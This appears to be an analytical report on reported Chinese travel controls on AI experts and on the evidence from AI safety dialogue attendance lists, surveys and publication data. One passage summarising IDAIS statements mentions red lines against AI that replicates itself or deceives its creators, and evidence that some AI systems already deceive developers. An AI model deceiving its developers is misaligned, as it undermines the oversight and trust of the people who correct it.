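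Bloomberg treated the travel controls in the September report as separate from Order No. 841, which had taken effect 13 days before the report. The order's export-control ban applies only after a breach of the rules, whereas an engineer can need travel approval simply because her work is valuable.

### How much the reports prove

The table sets out who gave the news organisations their information. It shows the original reports, not the many articles that repeated them.

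| Original report | People covered | Control | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, 28 February 2025 | Leading AI entrepreneurs, researchers and executives | Advice, notice and debriefing | "People familiar with the matter" |
| The Information, 14 March 2025 | Some research and development staff at DeepSeek | Limits set by the employer | Three people familiar with the company |
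| Financial Times, 25 March 2026 | Two founders of Manus | Ban during a review | Three people on the meeting, two of them on the ban |
| Bloomberg in The Straits Times, 26 May 2026 | Selected staff of private AI firms | Approval | "People familiar with the matter" |
| Bloomberg in The Business Times, 28 September 2026 | Some spouses and children | Approval | The same phrase, with two people on the notices to families |

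The Financial Times figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*. No Chinese authority confirmed any of these reports when journalists asked. The State Council's press office did not immediately answer Reuters about the 2025 advice, and the industry ministry did not reply to either of Bloomberg's faxes. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg in May. No government body has published a list of who needs approval or the criteria for choosing them.

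Chinese officials normally stay silent about security measures, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Agreement between separate newsrooms matters more, and two of them reported a requirement to give notice of travel. The Journal reported it in 2025, and Bloomberg's own sources said in 2026 that some private-sector engineers had for some time had to report their travel plans. The evidence for an approval requirement depends much more heavily on Bloomberg. On the day of the May report, Reuters wrote that it could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

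There are still good reasons to take Bloomberg's reporting seriously. State employers have long used the same method, DeepSeek had reportedly applied its own version a year before, and Bloomberg returned to the subject after four months with new details. Some prominent people at private firms probably do need permission, but how many is unknown. The Next Web wrote of "several thousand researchers" as the affected population grows, but it gave no source, and Bloomberg gave no figure.

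Repetition made the evidence look both larger and stronger than it was:

- Firstpost wrote in March 2025 that the government had issued an order prohibiting AI experts from visiting the United States. The Journal had reported advice.
- The Next Web attributed to Bloomberg a report that top engineers had to surrender their passports. Bloomberg's article mentions passports only when it describes the practice at state-owned enterprises.
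- Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* said that the restrictions applied at two companies, which Bloomberg had named only as examples.
- Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), from Slovenia, announced in its headline that top AI experts may not travel abroad. Its text says that they need permission.
- Nusca, in his newsletter for Fortune, stated the ban on the Manus founders as a fact, while Bloomberg had still attributed it to the Financial Times a day earlier.

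None of the original reports said that China had banned its AI researchers from travelling, but a reader who counted these articles as separate evidence would conclude that it had.

The controls probably tightened in roughly the order they were reported, from advice to required approval and then to required approval for families. But the dates of the reports show when journalists learned of the controls, not when the controls began. The unnamed founder cancelled the American trip in 2024, before anyone had reported the advice, and Bloomberg's sources described the duty to report travel as an established practice.

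Sightings of staff abroad would not settle the matter either. If an Alibaba engineer gave a talk in Europe in July 2026, she might have received permission or never have needed it. It would be stronger evidence if a company's well-known people stopped appearing abroad after May 2026 while their junior colleagues continued to travel, because Bloomberg's sources say the agencies choose people by importance.

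### The reported motives

Nearly every account mentions the fear that travellers will reveal secrets. The Journal's sources said officials worried that experts would disclose confidential information about China's progress in AI. According to The Decoder's summary, officials also feared that American companies would buy or license Chinese technology and that skilled people would move abroad.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was not surprised by the last of these fears. He told Information Age that American technology companies were offering salaries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Walsh had no inside knowledge of the policy, but NDTV's report on the DeepSeek limits also mentions a wish to stop key employees from leaving.

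Officials also worried that a foreign government might detain an executive and use them in negotiations. They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecommunications company Huawei, whom Canadian police arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. A travel control based on this fear protects the executive as well as the state, and some executives may have been glad of an excuse not to go.

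These motives affect a safety dialogue differently. If officials fear leaks, organisers may be able to reassure them by choosing topics carefully. Changing the agenda does not help if officials fear that travellers will be detained, because that risk depends on the location. Switzerland, for example, is neutral but has an extradition treaty with the United States.

The rule for families fits the fear of emigration best. An executive's child is unlikely to carry trade secrets abroad, but an executive whose family is still in China has a strong reason to return. If officials reason this way, the rule might even make them more willing to let the executive attend a two-day meeting alone, though none of the reports says so.

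Neither of Bloomberg's articles mentions AI safety dialogues. The closest event in the summaries of the Journal's report is the Paris summit. Officials do not seem to have designed the controls with such dialogues in mind, and no report shows how they treat requests to attend one. They might see such a meeting as useful diplomacy or as an unusually good opportunity for foreign intelligence services, and their views may differ from one official to another.

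### Three invitations to Geneva

If the organisers of a two-day AI safety meeting in Geneva invited a professor at a state university, an engineer at a frontier lab and a ministry official, an exit ban could stop any of them from going. Without a ban, the three would have to meet very different requirements to travel.

Published rules cover most of what the professor must do. She needs approval from her university, and usually from the body that oversees it, and she must travel on an official passport. She also has a briefing before the trip and an interview after it. If she is famous, she may face further restrictions. Bloomberg mentions some on prominent university researchers that no published rule describes.

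The engineer has fewer published rules to follow. She can use an ordinary passport, but she must tell border officers the true reason for her trip if they ask, and comply with the technology export rules. The law requires her to get approval only if her job gives her access to state secrets.

Everything else about her trip is based on press reports. If an agency has listed her as strategically important, she needs its permission to travel, with no published deadline for an answer or way to appeal. Her employer may be holding her passport, as High-Flyer reportedly did. She may have to describe the meeting to the authorities when she returns, although the Journal reported this requirement for executives visiting Western countries, and she is not an executive. If she is important enough, her husband might need permission to come with her. A less prominent colleague might only have to report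 the trip, or might be able to book a flight immediately.

Published rules again cover nearly all the controls on the ministry official's travel. His superiors approve the trip and its purpose, he travels on an official passport, and he needs further approval if his post gives him access to secrets. The reports of 2025 and 2026 concern private firms and their executives' families, so they describe no additional controls on him. If his ministry wants to send someone to Geneva, he will probably be able to go.

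The organisers see none of this, and may receive the same short apology from a professor whose university refused the trip, an engineer still waiting for an agency to answer and an engineer who is too busy.

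## Attendance records of AI safety meetings since 2023

Many organisers publish the names of those who signed a meeting's closing statement, and a few publish full delegate lists. These records help to check three suspected effects of the controls: that fewer Chinese participants attended as each control took effect, that organisers moved meetings to China or third countries, and that academics kept coming while frontier lab staff stayed away. Organisers may never learn why an invited engineer stayed at home.

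### Counting the Chinese participants

The best records come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum supports the series. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements and usually their employers.

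The table counts people who work in mainland China. It also includes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, although the lists give no employer for her. It leaves out people who work in Zurich, London or Singapore. It counts staff of state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory as academics, although some of these institutes train large models. It counts two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, as officials. A dash means no reliable count is available.

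| Date | Meeting and place | Chinese participants | Academics and institutes | Frontier-lab staff | Officials, past or present | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 October 2023 | IDAIS, near Oxford | 4 of 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI summit, Bletchley Park | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | 13 of 24 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI summit, Seoul | – | – | – | – | – |
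| 5–8 September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | 12 of 32 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI summit, Paris | – | – | – | – | – |
| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | 15 of 32 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 28–31 October 2025 | Digital economy dialogue, Beijing | 16 of 24 | About 10 | 0 | None by current post | About 6 |
| 16–20 February 2026 | AI summit, New Delhi | – | – | – | – | – |
| 17–19 April 2026 | IDAIS, London | At least 2 | At least 2 | – | – | – |
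| Since October 2019 | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, 12 rounds | – | – | – | – | – |

The IDAIS figures count signatures, which do not always match attendance. IDAIS describes Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai, but he is not among the signatories. The IDAIS list for Venice omits Ya-Qin Zhang, but another version on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, includes him. The table counts him because a photo caption in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places him there in person. The date of the first session also varies by source. IDAIS gives 31 October 2023, the eve of the Bletchley summit, but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18–20 October.

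The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) includes a proper delegation list. Most of the 16 Chinese delegates worked at universities or research institutes, and the others came from finance, the chip industry and trade associations. Some were probably former officials, since the convenors mention former officials, but the list gives only current posts.

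Yaqi Li's China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) mentions delegations of nearly 40 experts to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue but does not say how many were Chinese.

Attendance at the summits is harder to count because governments tend to publish the names of countries and organisations, not of people. Chinese attendees at Bletchley included a vice-minister of science and technology, several academics, and representatives of Alibaba and Tencent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the presence of senior Chinese AI figures there as a step towards the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of Chinese institutions that serves as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA was new at the time of the Paris summit, which DeepSeek's founder declined to attend. Low Chinese attendance in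 New Delhi would be weak evidence that security controls kept people away, because the Lunar New Year fell on the summit's second day.

### What the meetings produced

Each IDAIS session ended with a joint statement. The Oxford statement called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines, among them that nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, deceive its creators or help build weapons of mass destruction. The Venice statement called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between states and research on how to verify safety claims. The Shanghai statement cited evidence that some AI systems already deceive their developers, and called for rigorous safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after release.

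The London statement, printed in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is the most specific. It warns that non-state groups with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. It asks governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. It says delays are particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release. Yao and Zhang signed the statement even though several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. This is mild evidence that senior Chinese academics can still say things abroad that some companies at home may not like.

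The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue produced a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It addresses misunderstandings over terms like those Jack Shanahan described from the military talks.

The digital economy delegates recommended that neither country attack the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also wanted leading labs and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, which the delegates could not easily hold themselves because none of them came from a lab.

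The government summits mostly produced declarations. China signed those from Bletchley and Paris, and at Seoul the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined other developers in making voluntary safety commitments.

### Numbers after each control

Across the four complete IDAIS lists, the number of Chinese signatories rose from 4 to 15. Much of the rise comes from location, since people who work in China made up about half of the signatories at each of the two sessions held there. The sessions abroad are a fairer comparison, with Chinese signatories making up 4 of 19 near Oxford and 12 of 32 in Venice eleven months later. The revised State Secrets Law took effect between the two, and it evidently did not stop a dozen people in China from signing a statement written in Italy. The series was also growing, so the law could have discouraged a few people without visibly reducing the total.

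The attendance lists cannot show what effect the revised Counter-Espionage Law had, because the scientists first met more than three months after it came into force. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019, so its records could cover the period before the revision. If its convenors published the delegation list for every round, outsiders could see whether the Chinese side shrank or changed after July 2023.

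In his essay, Li cites the survival of these dialogues to argue that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" while cooperation between the two governments collapsed. The meetings, institutions and joint publications he relies on are good evidence that the channels stayed open, but weaker evidence that cooperation intensified. A dialogue can hold its twelfth round on schedule with a smaller or less candid delegation than it had at its sixth.

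Yao and Zhang both travelled to London in April 2026, although Chinese officials had reportedly advised in early 2025 against visiting the United States and its close allies, such as Britain. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Fu Ying spoke about catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, and that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for official AI talks to resume. These trips are only a partial test of the advice, because it mainly concerned company executives and none of the four ran an AI company at the time. A full list of London attendees would be more informative, since a fall from the 12 at Venice would raise the question of who had dropped out.

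Of the 25 people working in China who signed at least one of the four statements, 11 signed more than one. Yao and Zhang signed all four, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, signed three each. But none of the four signatories from frontier labs signed more than one.

Travel controls do not explain every name that disappears from the lists. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, had three people on the Beijing list, two on the Venice list and none on the Shanghai list, though its staff did not need passports to reach Shanghai. The United States had put the institute on its export blacklist four months before the Shanghai meeting, which may or may not be connected.

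### Where the meetings took place

IDAIS has alternated between Europe and China, meeting in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and then London. The Beijing session came almost a year before the first press report of travel advice, so the organisers did not need a travel control to make them meet in China. If the 2025 advice had forced the series to move to China, it probably would not have met in London the following year.

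A more ordinary reason for holding the session in Shanghai may be that foreign scientists already coming to the city for the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, could attend both in one trip. The session ended on 25 July 2025, the day before the conference opened. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as a hub for workshops, policy dialogues and side events.

A session in China also gives foreign scientists access to people who are not on the list. In both Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists held their own discussions, then met senior Chinese officials and company executives and presented the statement to them. In Venice they presented it to a group of policymakers that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. An organiser who wants Chinese laboratories to hear a safety proposal therefore has a good reason to meet in China, whatever the travel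 rules.

No IDAIS session has taken place in the United States, even before Chinese officials reportedly advised people against going there. American visas are probably part of the reason. Third countries have long helped by hosting meetings. Thailand hosted the Track 2 talks on military AI in May 2024, and Singapore hosted a conference in April 2025 that led to a statement on safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries, according to Li. The Singapore conference took place weeks after the first reports of the travel advice and of passport limits at DeepSeek.

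A drift towards meeting in China is easier to see outside the specialist safety dialogues. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), an article by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presents exchanges with the United States as continuing in narrower, non-sensitive fields. Every exchange that it dates to 2026 took place in China. This is only weak evidence of a drift, because a broadcaster in Beijing would naturally choose examples in China.

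### Academics and laboratory staff

Academics clearly outnumber laboratory staff. Of the 44 Chinese signatures on the four lists, 31 belong to academics and institute researchers and 4 to people from frontier labs:

- Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing.
- Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, also signed in Beijing.
- Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist, signed in Venice. He is a Tsinghua professor as well, so he may have travelled under the university's rules.
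- Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed in Shanghai.

Lab staff provided 3 of the 28 Chinese signatures at the two sessions in China and 1 of the 16 at the two sessions abroad. This fits the idea that lab staff find it harder to go abroad, but the difference is too small to support it.

The imbalance predates the reported travel controls on private firms. No lab employee signed near Oxford in 2023, and only one did in Venice in 2024. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, the two companies Bloomberg named in its report on travel approvals, has anyone on any of the four lists, so the controls cannot have ended their participation.

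Western frontier labs are no better represented than Chinese ones. Only one of their employees, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, appears on the lists, in Venice and again in Shanghai. The digital economy dialogue had no frontier-lab staff among its 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates. Chinese travel rules do not explain why OpenAI's staff were absent from a meeting in Beijing. IDAIS set out to gather leading scientists, and many of the most famous ones work at universities.

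China's choice of representatives probably also contributes to the small number of engineers at these meetings. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao were among the speakers when CnAISDA introduced itself to foreigners in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Xue presented it as a network meant to ease international dialogue. If Chinese institutions keep sending the same respected professors to speak for the country, foreign organisers will see few engineers even when engineers are free to travel.

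These lists are so short that the effect of a new control would be hard to detect. If the next session abroad had 12 Chinese members, each with the 1-in-12 chance of coming from a frontier lab that the Venice list suggests, there would be about a 35% chance that none came from a lab, even without a new control. One list without lab staff after May 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of a block, and it would take several to attribute their absence to the approval requirement with confidence.

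### Meetings after May 2026

All five IDAIS sessions took place before Bloomberg's report of 26 May 2026 on travel approvals. Tsinghua posted its Chinese account of the London meeting a day after that report, so a reader who goes by the posting date could wrongly conclude that the meeting came after it. The evidence from after the report consists of a few appearances.

Xiao Qian has the clearest attendance record. She is the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which runs the dialogue with Brookings. In the summer of 2026 she appeared on stage with R. David Edelman, one of her American counterparts, at a United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva. Edelman discussed the event with his colleague Ryan Hass in Brookings' *From Geneva*, published on 1 July 2026.

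Her trip rules out a general ban on foreign travel by Chinese AI experts. It provides very little evidence about the reported approval requirement, because she works at a university and the reports concerned private firms. Her attendance would be equally likely whether the controls worked exactly as Bloomberg described or barely existed.

The World AI Conference in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July 2026, drew far more people, but its records contain even less about travel. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reports that Xi gave the keynote address and that the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended. The premier had opened the event a year earlier. On the day before the conference, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in the city, according to Shanghai Municipal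 Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). One forum drew more than 300 representatives of governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society, according to the organisers' account, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

The Chinese government would not invite so many foreigners to Shanghai if it wanted to cut its AI community off from them, but the invitations are consistent with wanting contact to happen where it can supervise it. Chinese engineers can attend without leaving the country, so even high attendance by engineers would not show whether any of them could have gone to a meeting in Geneva.

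Some exchange also continues through written documents. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, lists among its contributors Hu Naying of CAICT, who had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the year before. In March, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an IDAIS regular until 2024, signed a declaration on AI from The Elders, a group of former world leaders. People can contribute to such documents by email, so scientists who cannot travel can still take part, and a person's name on one is almost no evidence that they can travel.

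Of these events, the Geneva conference is the only one where a named Chinese expert is recorded as attending abroad after 26 May. There is no comparable record of a frontier-lab engineer travelling abroad or being refused permission by an agency.

### What organisers say about absences

Organisers' public statements do not mention large numbers of cancellations by Chinese members, which organisers would have been the first to notice. When Hass asked Edelman about the difficulties the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had faced over seven years, Edelman named the lack of trust between the governments and the ups and downs of the wider relationship, and did not mention travel permission. The Safe AI Forum had announced its fifth IDAIS session for early 2026 and held it in April, so there is no sign of a long postponement. Its chief executive, Fynn Heide, had led a delegation to Tsinghua the month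 before, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

The convenors' clearest complaint about people being kept out concerns the United States. The digital economy delegates asked it to ease conference visas for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors and to avoid unjustified refusals. They did not ask China to ease any travel restrictions. But the two sides wrote the document together after a meeting in Beijing, and the Chinese delegates had strong reasons not to use it to criticise their own government's security rules.

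Chinese scholars can raise the subject in general terms. On 14 May 2026, twelve days before Bloomberg's report, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security to justify "securitizing" scientific exchange or talent mobility. In the passage Concordia AI translated, she names neither the Chinese nor the US government. Readers in Beijing could take her warning as criticism of Washington, and she may have meant it that way.

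Organisers' silence is weak evidence because they depend on the goodwill of Chinese institutions for the next meeting, and a public complaint could harm a Chinese colleague more than a missed trip would. Many talks are also closed, and a cancellation at one would probably never become public. The Americans who went to Thailand for talks in 2024 asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the meeting was over, to "protect the process".

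A low-ranking delegation does not always reflect a restriction. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the American government took part only at working level in a UN dialogue on AI governance in summer 2026. Its officials were free to travel. Chinese invitees also sometimes stay away because they are ill, dislike long flights, have product launches to prepare or are not interested in the topic.

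None of the lists records who declined an invitation. Organisers could fill this gap without naming anyone by publishing how many people from Chinese labs they invited to each session, how many accepted and how many later withdrew. However, so few take part that a colleague might guess who had withdrawn. Combined totals for several sessions would be safer, and would still be more informative about the effect of travel approvals than another list of signatures.

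## Surveys, interviews and publication data on Chinese scientists' foreign contacts

Social scientists have studied why some scientists do not travel abroad, which even complete figures on invitations would not explain. They have surveyed and interviewed researchers about their foreign contacts and counted papers with co-authors in different countries. Few of the researchers they questioned live in China, and hardly any of them work on AI.

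### Foreign scholars and their Chinese contacts

The most useful recent survey, Ito, Lim and colleagues' *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026), covers scholars in Japan who study China. It reached 574 people in March 2025 and received 362 usable responses. Of the respondents, 27.1% had met at least one obstacle to their research in the previous ten years. Chinese authorities had approached the contacts of 7.7%, and 6.6% reported cancelled interviews. One respondent described a rural development study that stopped abruptly on orders from higher authorities, even though a local Chinese university was a partner.

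Precautions were more common than incidents. About a quarter of the scholars avoided naming Chinese collaborators or sources in print, and 10.5% had given up a project or publication because it was too sensitive. Nearly a third said detentions of scholars in China had influenced their choice of topic at least somewhat.

American visa rules and prosecutions hardly affect a Japanese scholar's dealings with China, so these answers mostly reflect Chinese controls, along with the poor relations between Tokyo and Beijing. But the respondents study Chinese history, politics or literature, and their trouble with archives is weak evidence of what an AI engineer would face in travelling to Geneva. Scholars at think tanks, where many Track 2 members work, reported somewhat greater risks than those at universities, and Ito and colleagues suspect that policy-relevant institutions attract more scrutiny.

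The ten-year window also hides any change since the revision of the Counter-Espionage Law. The Japanese team adapted its questionnaire from a 2018 survey by Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex, which provides a baseline. That survey drew 562 responses, mostly from scholars at American institutions. About 12% reported that authorities had approached their contacts, and about 12% reported cancelled interviews. Both rates are higher than the Japanese ones, but this does not mean that the controls eased. Almost half of the Japanese respondents work in the humanities, and only 35.1% had visited mainland China for research since January 2020. Scholars who don't travel there have few interviews that could be cancelled.

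According to USCET, an American educational exchange organisation, scholars in the 2018 survey often learned the limits from local contacts and uneven enforcement, without seeing an explicit rule. A chilling effect can spread this way even if no requests are refused.

*An American Legal Scholar Returns to China* (Mahboubi, 2023) describes three weeks of meetings in June and July 2023, around the time the revised law took effect. Mahboubi's Chinese colleagues were eager to see him and as frank as ever, but many were unsure where the "red lines" now were, and some who used to test them had moved to safer subjects. He blames both governments for visa delays, refusals and harassment at the border, and thought the American side had recently been worse. His account is limited to his own meetings with old friends, who were probably the people most willing to see him.

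The CFR, an American think tank, reports that Chinese sources have become reluctant to talk privately with foreigners or share data with them. Some fear their own government's scrutiny, some have absorbed anti-American feeling, and many are affected by both. If that is right, even people who answer interview questions honestly may not give a single reason for their reluctance.

### Scholars who live in China

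Studies of scholars inside China are much rarer. According to Ito and colleagues, a 2025 article by Leng and Plantan provides evidence that Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from peers lead scholars there to censor themselves. These pressures are domestic, so American policy does not explain them. However, they mainly concern what scholars publish, and a scholar who is careful in print can still attend a workshop.

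CGHE, a British centre for research on higher education, conducted a study that was unusual in sampling scientists in both China and the United States. Its researchers interviewed 50 scientists and surveyed 150 in China, and interviewed 50 and surveyed 91 in the United States. They asked how the scientists had formed their partnerships, why they collaborated and what difficulties the pandemic and geopolitical tensions had caused. "Geopolitical tensions" covers both refused Chinese exit permits and refused American visas, so the category does not separate the effects of the two governments' controls. The study also sampled people who had already collaborated on COVID-19 research, so it left out scientists who were too nervous to start collaborating.

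Some senior Chinese scientists have spoken publicly, including three who wrote a commentary in *Nature* with three American colleagues. According to Christine Clark of the University of California San Diego, the commentary attributed the decline in collaboration to political tensions and restrictive policies in both countries. The Chinese scientists may well believe this, but it is also about as much as a scientist working in China could safely say.

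Nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI researchers in China how often an employer or an agency has refused them a trip. Such a survey would be difficult to run because China has regulated surveys with foreign involvement since 2004, and scientists who fear foreign contact have good reason not to tell a foreign researcher so. The most frightened scientists would be the least likely to reply, so the results would probably understate the problem.

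List experiments can partly address scientists' reluctance to answer sensitive survey questions. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have declined an invitation abroad because I feared trouble at home." Each person reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the second group have declined an invitation for that reason, and nobody can tell which ones. The method does not solve the problem of scientists who don't respond to the survey at all.

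### Joint papers on AI

Publication data come from public papers, so they don't depend on answers from frightened respondents. In April 2026 The Wire China reported that collaboration between China and the United States on AI research peaked in 2019, according to Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney. Her team analysed 1.4 million publications from the Web of Science, a citation database.

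The published study, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), divides the period from 2000 to 2025 into phases. Its abstract describes 2017–2021 as "peak collaboration amid geopolitical strain" and 2022–2025 as a split into two blocs. These phases are compatible with a peak in 2019, but they suggest that year was less of a sharp turning point than the news report implies.

The date when collaboration began to weaken also depends on the measure used. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that joint AI publications between China and the United States still grew in 2021, but by only 2.1%, the slowest rate since 2010. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites that figure and links the fall in machine learning's share of international papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*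 (2026) compared the links between countries with those that chance would produce, using papers published from 1990 to 2021. By that measure, ties between the two countries had long been weakening, even as their scientists wrote more papers together.

Similar choices explain some contradictory headlines. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) called China the Western world's leading collaborator on AI. Ling's *China is churning out AI research but ‘decoupled’ from global networks* reported that the Nature Index found China relatively cut off from networks led by the United States. Both can be true, because a country that publishes as much as China can be every other country's largest partner and still write most of its papers without foreign co-authors.

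*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner 2026) reports that the share of Chinese papers with no foreign co-author rose from about 77% in 2018 to 82% in 2025. But total output more than doubled, and Wagner's figures imply that the number of papers with a foreign co-author also rose, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000. Their share fell because purely domestic research grew faster, so the decline does not show a retreat from foreign collaboration.

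She also tested whether the share fell most in fields with military uses, as one would expect if security policy were driving the decline. Instead, it fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and other sensitive fields, and by 8 to 24 in fields such as psychology and nursing. Wagner classed fields as sensitive partly by American rules, but Chinese secrecy and export rules should also affect computer science more than nursing, so her result fits poorly with both explanations. It does not refute either, because AI was booming in these years and joint work in computer science might have grown much faster without the restrictions.

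Wagner's second test is less convincing. In about 9,000 computer science papers with Chinese authors, she found that some sensitive terms became rarer after 2018, although they did not become rarer worldwide. "Jamming", for example, fell by half in the Chinese papers and rose nearly fivefold globally. She suggests that authors were rewording their work to avoid attention, though she calls the data preliminary. Yet "drone" became seven times as common in the Chinese papers, and an author trying to look harmless would surely have dropped that word first. Even if she is right, the authors could have been trying to avoid the attention of American funders, Chinese security officers or both.

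Co-authorship is a poor measure of safety dialogue, since it requires no travel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who signed every IDAIS statement, could attend such meetings for years without producing a joint paper. Wagner adds that publication data do not capture the collaborations that fear prevented, because these never result in a paper.

### What the 2019 peak implies

The revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023, four years after the peak that Marina Zhang found. The reported travel controls on AI researchers came later still, so neither measure can have started the decline.

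Even so, a law can speed up or prolong a decline that began for other reasons. Detecting this would require comparing the rate of decline before and after July 2023. Older Chinese controls also predate the peak, so the timing does not rule out Chinese policy in general as a cause. Scholars who spoke to Swissinfo dated the tightening to Xi's rise to power in 2012 and the security laws that followed.

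Co-authorship data from after 2022 may also reflect the spread of AI writing tools. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), a study of papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, found that researchers who are not native English speakers had begun writing fewer papers with native speakers. One possible reason, which the study offers only as a hypothesis, is that AI tools now do the language editing that some of those co-authors used to do. If it is correct, Chinese scientists lost a practical reason to have foreign co-authors within months of the law's revision, and a simple before-and-after comparison would mistake the resulting decline for an effect of the law.

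### American measures as a rival explanation

American policy fits the timing of the peak better. The US Justice Department launched its China Initiative against economic espionage in 2018 and ended it in 2022. According to The Wire China, the initiative ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. *Science suffers collateral damage as US, China tensions rise* (Weerasekara, 2019) reported that by June 2019 researchers were already complaining that visa refusals and suspicion of espionage were damaging long-standing partnerships. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, published in The Strategist by an Australian security think tank, also dates the peak in joint research on critical technologies to 2019 and attributes the downturn to American policy. The pandemic followed within a year and would have reduced contact whatever either government did.

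The American effect also shows in what scientists say and do:

- In a survey of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States by Yu Xie and colleagues, 72% felt unsafe, according to *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023).
- Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that rising tensions made ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes.
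- The number of researchers with posts in both countries fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis for *Nature* that Scientific American cites.
- In an experiment with 7,154 American scientists, 48% gave unconditional support to a research proposal with a German partner, but only 30% did so when the partner was Chinese, according to SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*.

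The last result is the cleanest evidence on either side. The proposals were identical except for the partner's country, which the researchers assigned at random, so the country must explain the gap. An equivalent experiment in China would be more useful than another count of papers. It could offer scientists the same hypothetical workshop in Boston, Singapore or Shanghai.

### The NeurIPS dispute

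In March 2026 an American restriction at NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences on machine learning, drew a Chinese response. Chinese researchers had presented more papers at the 2025 conference than Americans did. According to The Wire China, the organisers, a foundation based in San Diego, published a handbook on 23 March that said they would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that includes dozens of Chinese companies and other bodies.

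The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott and withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend. Some Chinese scientists refused to help review papers. Four days after the announcement, the organisers apologised and reversed it. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and said they had meant only a narrower list aimed at terrorist groups and drug traffickers.

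CAST has kept its decision not to count papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. A Chinese researcher who used to help select the conference's papers said many colleagues would not submit any that year because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers.

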